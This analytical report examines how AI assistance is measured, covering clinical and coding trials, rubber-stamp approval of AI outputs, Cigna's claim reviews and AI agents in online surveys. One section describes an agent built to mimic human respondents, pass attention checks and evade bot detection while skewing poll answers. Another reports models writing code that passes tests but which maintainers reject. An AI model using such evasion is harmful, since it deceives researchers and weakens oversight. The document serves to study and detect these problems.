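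The Oxford team found three kinds of difficulty. People often didn't know what information to give the chatbot, slightly different questions produced very different answers, and the answers mixed good advice with bad, which users struggled to tell apart. A test without users would miss the first and third problems, because they arise when people ask questions and check the answers. The second is a fault in the models, but a benchmark that includes only one wording of each question can miss it.

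The participants were acting out a written case, and people with real symptoms might describe them more carefully, or might panic. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to what people would achieve with a chatbot from late 2026. But the trial is good evidence that a model can score very high when tested alone and still give its users no benefit.

Medical training doesn't necessarily close the gap between how well a model scores alone and how well people score when using it. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone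 scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they didn't test either explanation.

AI helps doctors more reliably when it points to something they can look at. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Sánchez suggests that such help is more reliable because a radiologist can inspect a marked patch on a scan in seconds, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

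### Software developers' speed

Programmers may find it easier to benefit from AI's abilities because they can run an answer to see whether it works. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the trial, 16 developers did 246 tasks in projects where they had worked for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

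Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. A company that surveyed these developers would have concluded that its new tools were a success.

An earlier trial at Google found the opposite. Researchers gave 96 of the company's engineers a complex task, and *How much does AI impact development speed* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI shortened it by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Google chose that task, whereas METR's developers worked on code they already knew well, so an assistant probably had less to add.

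METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were already using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, and that confidence interval also included zero.

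METR regards these estimates as unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had kept certain tasks out of the study. One said they avoided tasks that would take AI two hours but 20 hours by hand. If a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, the true average saving is 26%. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the measured saving will be 10%. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept doing half the work without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

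So the 2025 slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, and METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026. To measure what AI adds, researchers also need people who are willing to work without it. The follow-up showed that those who depend on AI most are the most likely to refuse, a problem that will get worse.

Other evidence about speed is easier to collect but less reliable. In a May survey by METR (2026), people reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI, but only a 1.4-fold to twofold increase in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of the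 company's researchers. His estimate assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with him. Programmers also no longer have to type each line themselves, so growth in lines of code doesn't show how much people contributed.

### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, which counts as a solution if it passes automated tests. In a real project, one of the maintainers responsible for the code would also have to accept the change.

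For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, all from 2024 or 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

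Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Success rates averaged 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. Some changes broke other code or failed to fix the problem, and others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many attempts went from failing the tests to passing them with poor-quality code, so the benchmark score rose while the share that maintainers would accept hardly changed.

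The gap may have been widening by about ten percentage points a year, but that trend largely disappears if we count only the models that led the field at release. The models also had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work after getting comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, and newer models may not have them.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that such tasks began as long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. The tests often check for one particular fix and may fail another that works just as well. METR found this in only one problem in a small sample of 27. Maintainers' standards may also change as AI writes and reviews more of their code. If they come to accept code they would once have sent back, the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions will close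 without the code getting any better.

### Grades with and without AI

When students use AI, their grades partly reflect the AI's work. A homework grade used to be decent evidence of what a student could do, because the student had usually solved the problems.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested how AI affects learning in a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. The experiment took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students practised with one of two GPT-4 tools or without AI. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had instructions that were meant to protect learning. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

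Practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. In the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while GPT Tutor largely avoided the harm. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would have wrongly concluded that GPT Base helped students learn. If the students without AI had averaged 40 out of 100 both times, the GPT Base group would have scored about 59 in practice and 33 in the exam.

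Students who used GPT Tutor had the best practice marks and roughly normal exam results. High marks on assisted work therefore don't show that students were harmed, or how much they learned.

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports a more positive result. The study randomly assigned 274 people to get hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no help with mathematics problems. People who got ChatGPT's hints learned more than those who got no help, and about as much as those who got tutors' hints. This fits the Turkish results fairly well, because a hint leaves the student with work to do, as GPT Tutor was designed to. How students use a model may matter more than how good the model is. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference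 in learning between versions of ChatGPT, even though GPT-4 scores higher than GPT-3.5 on reasoning benchmarks.

Adults learning on the job can have the same trouble. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. All then took a quiz without AI. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the rest. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, though all its members finished both tasks and four of the 26 others did not.

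Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
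| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or able programmers may have asked better questions. The comparison between people with and without the assistant is more reliable because they were assigned at random. The largest gap was in questions about debugging, a skill people need to supervise AI-written code. People without AI had run into a median of three errors, compared with one for people with it, and had to work out what was wrong.

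The experiment had no bearing on anyone's job, and it lasted about an hour, so it can't show whether the AI users would have caught up after a month with the library. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do the whole task to reduce learning further, since they require even less of the person. Their pilot studies also had a problem similar to METR's. On one recruitment platform, about a third of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and a quarter still did after an explicit warning.

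### Experienced doctors working without AI

Someone who already has a skill might lose it through lack of use. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous growth. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI assistance raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%.

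Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced an Olympus AI detection system in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced the system, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations. In the three months after, while they were using AI with other patients, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations.

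A hospital's overall figures could easily hide such a fall. Suppose half of its examinations use AI and have a detection rate of 36%, while the rate for unassisted examinations drops from 28.4% to 22.4%. The overall rate is then 29.2%, slightly higher than before.

But the study doesn't establish that AI caused the drop. Nobody assigned which doctors would be exposed to AI, and the patients in the two periods differed in sex and sedation rates. Zhou notes that the study also doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

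Later research is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using an AI system called GI Genius. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the rate went from 31.9% to 39.5% and then to 36.3%, but the change from first to last was not significant after adjustment for differences between patients. These doctors had also gained well over a year of practice in the meantime, which could have masked some loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, describes a three-year, single-centre study by Okumura and colleagues that also found no decline in unassisted detection.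 That research team included developers of the AI system.

The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right, because Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors while AI was part of their routine, and Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after it was removed. Doctors may look less attentively when they are used to a machine pointing things out, then recover once the machine is gone. Even a temporary effect would matter whenever the system failed. There is better evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill than that it takes away one they already have, because the studies of learners were randomised.

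### Testing people and AI together

Human-uplift trials, such as the Oxford and METR experiments, measure what access to AI adds to people's performance. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose building the same idea into benchmarks through "centaur evaluations". According to *UpBench* (2025), they argue that people and AI systems should solve the tasks together, so that the results show how well AI augments human work as well as how well it replaces it.

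With scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together, one can calculate two differences:

uplift = joint score − human score

human contribution = joint score − AI score

In Goh and colleagues' trial, the median score was 76 for doctors using AI, 74 for doctors without it and 92 for the AI alone. The uplift was therefore only 2 points, and the human contribution was −16. Neither figure can be calculated from the joint score alone. Someone who accepts every AI suggestion will get the AI's score, which could look like excellent teamwork.

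*CentaurEval (2025)*, a coding benchmark, does compare all three. Of its 15 best performers, 12 reported relying on AI for high-level strategy, and the paper concludes that language models are becoming partners in reasoning. This may improve the solutions, but it also means that AI is moving into the part of the work that people usually expect to keep.

Neither difference measures how people's skills change over time. The GPT Base students had a large uplift during practice but did worse on their own afterwards. Sánchez argues that researchers should test clinicians both with and without AI, and this seems right for students and programmers too. The unassisted test should come after a period of regular use and include a comparison group that never had the tool, though such groups will be increasingly hard to find.

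These trials are also slow. Running a new model through a benchmark may take a day, but researchers running a trial have to recruit people, pay them and wait for results. The Oxford results appeared in February 2026 but covered models from 2024, while the top score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 rose from 13% to 98% in about a year. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans (2026)*, a position paper, describes changing how the field evaluates AI as difficult but feasible.

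### Whether stronger models make the human step unnecessary

One could instead conclude from a human contribution of −16 points that the doctors should not have been involved. If a model does better alone than with a person, the simplest way to improve results is to remove the person, and the solo benchmark would be the right test after all.

For some tasks this is already correct. Sánchez describes a system that checks people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading the images. In a trial with 900 people, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without the disease, which met the targets researchers had set in advance. Stronger models could also take over steps that people now do badly. For example, a chatbot that asked about a stiff neck would no longer depend on the patient to mention it. In my four-step calculation, I assumed that a better model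 leaves the human steps unchanged, but that assumption gets weaker as models learn to question their users and explain their answers.

Some steps are harder to hand over to a model. In the Oxford trial, the models scored 94.9% when given the doctors' scenario, but in ordinary life only the patient knows where it hurts, and the patient decides whether to go to hospital. The treatment a patient wants can also depend on what they are willing to endure. When the purpose of a task is for someone to learn, a model that does the work for them defeats that purpose, however good the model is.

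Where the objection does hold, solo scores become a better guide to people's welfare because they measure the AI, which now produces the result. They can't show whether people still affect that result, but a centaur evaluation can, at least for the tasks it covers. If teams with very different human members all end up with the AI's own answers, the people are no longer making a difference.

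## Approval rates and other records of human review

To show that people are in charge of an AI system, an organisation usually points to records it already keeps: signatures, approval and override rates, how many cases people reviewed and how long they spent on each. These records all depend on some version of the participation assumption.

| Record | What it counts | What it assumes about the reviewer |
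|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | Decisions that carry an authorised person's name | They read the case and were free to refuse |
| Approval rate | Machine outputs that the reviewer accepts | They would have rejected a bad one |
| Override rate | Machine outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes | They step in when the machine is wrong, and improve the result |
| Review count | Cases that pass through a person | They gave the thousandth case as much attention as the first |
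| Time per case | Time between opening a case and deciding it | They spent that time thinking about the case |

These assumptions were fairly safe when the reviewer also had to produce the decision. A doctor who wrote a letter refusing to pay for a treatment had to know something about the patient. If software drafts the letter, the doctor can sign it without knowing anything about the patient, and the signature looks the same.

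### What an approval rate can reveal

Suppose an AI system processes 10,000 invoices and gets 2% of them wrong. A person then approves or rejects each one, and never rejects one the system got right.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Errors let through | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 200 | 0 | 98% |
| Catches 30% of errors | 60 | 140 | 99.4% |
| Never looks | 0 | 200 | 100% |

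The whole range from perfect review to no review spans two percentage points, and the reviewer who never looks has the highest rate. In general,

approval rate = 1 − e·c − (1 − e)·f,

where e is the share of items that are wrong, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and f is the share of correct items they reject by mistake. An organisation usually knows only the approval rate. If f is zero, a rate of 99.4% fits a reviewer who catches 30% of the errors in a system that is wrong 2% of the time. It fits a perfect reviewer equally well if the system is wrong only 0.6% of the time. To tell these apart, the organisation needs a separate estimate of e or c, which it could get by having specialists recheck a random sample or by planting known errors.

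A low approval rate doesn't prove careful review either. Someone who rejects one invoice in 50 at random, without reading any, approves 98%, the same share as the perfect reviewer, but catches only about four of the 200 errors. Reviewers might start rejecting invoices at random if a manager demanded more overrides as evidence of attention.

The approval rate is even less informative when there are fewer cases. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 invoices a month and 2% of invoices contain errors. A perfect reviewer will find nothing to reject in about 13% of months, and a reviewer who catches 30% of errors will reject nothing in about 55% of months. One month of 100% approval is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer has stopped checking.

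Better AI makes the problem worse. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, the approval rates under perfect review and no review differ by only 0.2 percentage points. Better AI can also hide a decline in review. Suppose the system improves from 2% errors to 0.5%, and the reviewer, who used to catch every error, stops reading. The approval rate rises from 98% to 100%, mostly because the system improved, but 50 errors in every 10,000 cases now get through, up from none.

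### Automation bias

People tend to defer to automated systems, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, reviews the evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission when they follow the machine's advice despite evidence that the advice is wrong. In research by Parasuraman and Manzey, which Green cites, both experts and novices showed the bias, and training and instructions did not prevent it.

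Working conditions encourage deference too. Hindi (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. If 2% of cases are wrong and checking one properly takes five minutes, a reviewer spends more than four hours on average to find each error. A reviewer who accepts every output without checking finishes sooner and is still right 98% of the time.

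Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large experiment on this kind of review. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that followed 50 or more earlier requests.

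Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in finding that people review badly. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, but they knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes were the same throughout. But testers who got through 50 requests may have been the quickest to click from the start, so fatigue may not explain all of the decline.

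### How people approve agents' actions in practice

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to the same article. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and used the term "approval fatigue" for people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. If the two figures are comparable, the rejection rate more than halved. The agent may have started making better requests, or its users may have stopped reading them, since either would raise the approval rate.

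Most of the remaining rejections are probably of harmless commands. If users caught 13.6% of bad commands, as the testers did, and rejected nothing else, about 22% of all requests would have to be bad to produce a 3% rejection rate. It seems more likely that many users reject harmless commands because they want the agent to do something else.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms users can judge, and they see it before anyone has spent much time on the task. Some of these rejections may only be requests for small changes, but the contrast suggests that people give more thought to an occasional question about what they want than to a long series of technical ones.

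An approval rate also leaves out every action for which the agent never asked permission. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. If a user's rules automatically approve 800 of an agent's 1,000 actions, and the user approves 194 of the other 200, the approval rate is 97%, even though the user was asked about only a fifth of the actions.

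People give agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of an Anthropic study from February, describes trust building up gradually. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises the study, people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The study notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the increase may come from people adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had. Some may also come from selection, since the most experienced users are those who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

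Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Both trends make sense if people stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something looks wrong. This kind of supervision may be better than a beginner's habit of clicking yes, but it leaves no approvals in the log, which looks the same when the user is away.

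Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans have used the automated check by default, unless the user or their administrator chose otherwise. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems before they are made. As more sessions use the check, the approval rate will cover a smaller and less typical set of actions.

### Who reviews code written by AI

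In an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with some coding agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. A project counts whether an agent wrote one line or all of its code, so this figure doesn't measure how much code AI writes.

Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code each day as they did before, so reviewers probably have much more to read. If people spent the same total time on review, each line would get an eighth of the attention. Nobody has published good figures on how much of that code a person reads, and a repository typically records which account approved a change but not whether anyone studied it.

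Companies' own accounts suggest that human review is moving to the end of the process. At Adobe, an agent builds and checks changes to pricing and promotional pages, then sends the finished changes to engineers. At the robotics company Nuro, agents work overnight and return code for people to review in the morning. This could improve review, because a finished change is easier to understand than a stream of separate commands. But a reviewer who sees only the result may miss what the agent tried or which alternatives it rejected.

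In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests. A team that approved nearly all such changes from the same models would almost certainly be applying a lower standard. But the maintainers also rejected many human-written changes that their projects had already merged, so what counts as an error depends partly on the reviewer, even among attentive experts.

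### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The most detailed public case of nominal human review comes from American health insurance and began long before chatbots. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

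Cigna's PxDx system compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis and flags combinations that aren't on the company's list. According to former employees, doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening patients' files. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at an average of 1.2 seconds each, and would have taken 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

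Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody was denied care because refusals came after treatment. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed PxDx, argued that it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse and that checking each one by hand would be wasteful. The doctors signed so quickly that their signatures added almost no information about individual patients. Most of the refusals could still have been correct if the list was accurate, but the speed of review can't show whether it was.

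Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, so appeals would provide little check on its refusals. Even if every appeal succeeded, 95% of refusals would stand, and a manager could mistake that for accuracy. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 blood test Cigna refused to cover, lost his first appeal. He won seven months after the test, when an independent reviewer examined his records.

Cigna used speed as a measure of its doctors' performance and sent them monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients'* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, who reviewed cases that nurses had flagged or were unsure about. Day says she kept finding mistakes in the files. In one, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient, which would have led to a refusal if Day hadn't noticed. She cleared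 fewer cases than many colleagues, and says her bosses warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. An auditor might have taken her long review times as a sign of care, but they counted against her on the company's scorecard.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. The company argued that its doctors made the decisions because they used its PxDx system and approved or denied the claims. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that a health plan that promises a decision by a medical director does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court assumed for the purposes of the motion that the patients' allegations were true, so it did not find that Cigna had broken the law. It also dismissed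 part of the case, including some claims by three patients whose bills had not gone through PxDx.

Cigna (2025) denies in its answer that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the patients' claims broke federal benefits law. The case is still open. In a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August 2026, the two sides reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that the two remaining patients have until 29 October to ask to represent a wider class, with other motions due by May 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

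### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness may not help much if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions don't prevent the bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

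These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the examples above, is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, the new date is in August 2028.

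Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing, if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for a human to intervene and contest the result.

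The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation could add someone who signs everything and then argue that its decisions aren't fully automated. European regulators have tried to close it with guidance that the person's involvement must be meaningful and that they must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A reviewer who signed 50 refusals in ten seconds probably wouldn't qualify. But neither Article 14 nor Article 22 sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, so an organisation could meet many of the requirements on paper with a trained, authorised reviewer who catches very few.

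*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default answer in new American rules for AI in government, including the White House's policy framework and legislation in several states.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight expected of them, and that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. The promise of human review reassures people without fixing the algorithm. It also lets the agency and its supplier blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

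How much harm a promise of human review does depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a benefits agency buys software that wrongly cuts off 200 of every 10,000 claimants, and its caseworkers catch 30% of these mistakes. If the agency would have bought the software anyway, requiring review saves 60 people from losing their benefits. If officials agreed to the purchase only because caseworkers would check the results, the requirement has led to 140 wrongful decisions, though these must be compared with the mistakes caseworkers made on their own. Green's evidence that people oversee algorithms badly is stronger than the evidence on how often oversight rules change what governments buy, which is much harder to observe.

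Green proposes that a government agency first justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would review this case before the agency could go ahead. A high approval rate would be poor evidence for such a review, since it could mean either that the system is good or that reviewers aren't checking its decisions. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post that treats rubber-stamping as a sign of disempowerment, suggests sending reviewers examples they should flag and seeing whether they do. One commenter replies that this would miss institutional failures, such as when a reviewer correctly reports a problem but the organisation responds slowly or fears the legal liability of admitting it.

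There is a good case for keeping rules that require human review even where the review is weak. Cigna's health plans and California law both required a qualified person to decide claims, so the patients suing the company could argue that nobody had properly reviewed theirs. If the law had allowed fully automatic refusals, a review time of 1.2 seconds would have been irrelevant. A reviewer with time to ask can also learn things about a person's circumstances that the software has no field for.

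Mandatory review also protects people by making refusals expensive. Former Cigna executives told ProPublica that refusing a claim through the usual review by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company often found it cheaper to pay small bills. PxDx removed most of that cost. In 2014, Cigna was paying for every claim for a certain nerve test without review, and it considered adding the test to the PxDx list. It estimated that the change would let it refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Few of those refusals would have been worth making if a doctor had needed to read each file.

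## Surveys, public comments and votes as signals to institutions

A doctor's time made each refusal expensive for Cigna, and giving an institution an opinion similarly takes people's time. Institutions learn what people want mainly through surveys, comments on proposed rules, letters to officials and elections. A survey might take someone ten minutes and a letter an hour. A legislator who receives 500 letters about a bridge therefore has evidence that 500 people hold a view and care enough to spend about an hour expressing it.

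Software can weaken that evidence by writing letters for people who don't exist or never agreed to them. It can also help real people write a letter in a minute. The count is then accurate, but it shows much less about how strongly they feel. In Britain, a service called Objector offers residents "policy-backed objections in minutes" to building plans near their homes. A couple in Kent designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours on the planning process, according to *SB 1159* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An objection sent through the service may come from someone who could never have spared that time or from someone who barely minds the plan.

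Elections are better protected than surveys and public comments, because officials check who is eligible and count one vote per person. Even if the count stays accurate, however, governments may have less reason to act on it.

### AI respondents in online surveys

Much survey research relies on online panels, whose members answer questionnaires for small payments. Some members click at random to get the money, so researchers include attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested whether an AI agent could pass these checks.

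The agent has two layers. One reads the survey page, including the sound and still frames from any video, and enters the answers. It pauses for as long as a person would need to read each question, and types one key at a time with plausible mistakes. The other layer, OpenAI's language model o4-mini, generates the answers. It receives an invented identity (age, gender, race, education, income and home state) and a record of its previous answers to keep new ones consistent. One prompt of about 500 words covers every question.

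Westwood ran 20 attention checks 300 times each, and the agent failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of the tasks meant to catch machines, which are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It was less convincing on general knowledge, getting 75% of state capitals right, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

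Adding a single instruction to favour the Republican party raised the share of trials in which the agent chose the Republican candidate for 2028 from 38.3% to 97.3%. The opposite instruction lowered it to 1%. The party the agent claimed to belong to hardly changed, so a pollster who adjusted the sample for party membership would not correct the distortion.

Very few such answers can change the result of a close poll. If a candidate leads by a share *d* in a poll of *n* people, about *n·d* false responses for the other candidate erase the lead. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 false responses would have changed who was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which had an average of 1,599 respondents. In a poll of average size, those numbers correspond to leads of about 0.6 and 3.3 percentage points. It would have taken 55 to 97 false responses to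 put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. Averaging several polls doesn't remove the error from false answers that all favor the same candidate.

All of this assumes that the agents get into the sample. Polls that pick people by random telephone numbers or postal addresses are probably immune, as Westwood says, because nobody can volunteer for them. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, add that passing one survey is much easier than staying on a managed panel, where the company checks devices and tracks each member's behaviour over time. They also object that Westwood withheld the code. One of the five researchers works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise it. The journal that published the original study rejected their reply, but they were right that nobody had yet shown such agents operating at scale on a real panel.

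In October, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues put 12 detection tests into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person, a range of AI agents, and members of seven online survey platforms (*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, 2026). Five of the tests separated the people from the agents well. One measured typing patterns, another set tasks most people can't do, two hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read, and the last was Google's reCAPTCHA.

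| Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| MTurk | 41.0% |

These figures are only rough counts of agents, because someone answering at home may paste text or look things up, and each platform supplied only 76 to 205 responses. Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from that of the people tested in person. A pollster's choice of panel matters more than the average rate. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that also found large differences between suppliers. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a person probably hadn't written, but at a thirteenth company the detection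 tool flagged about 16%.

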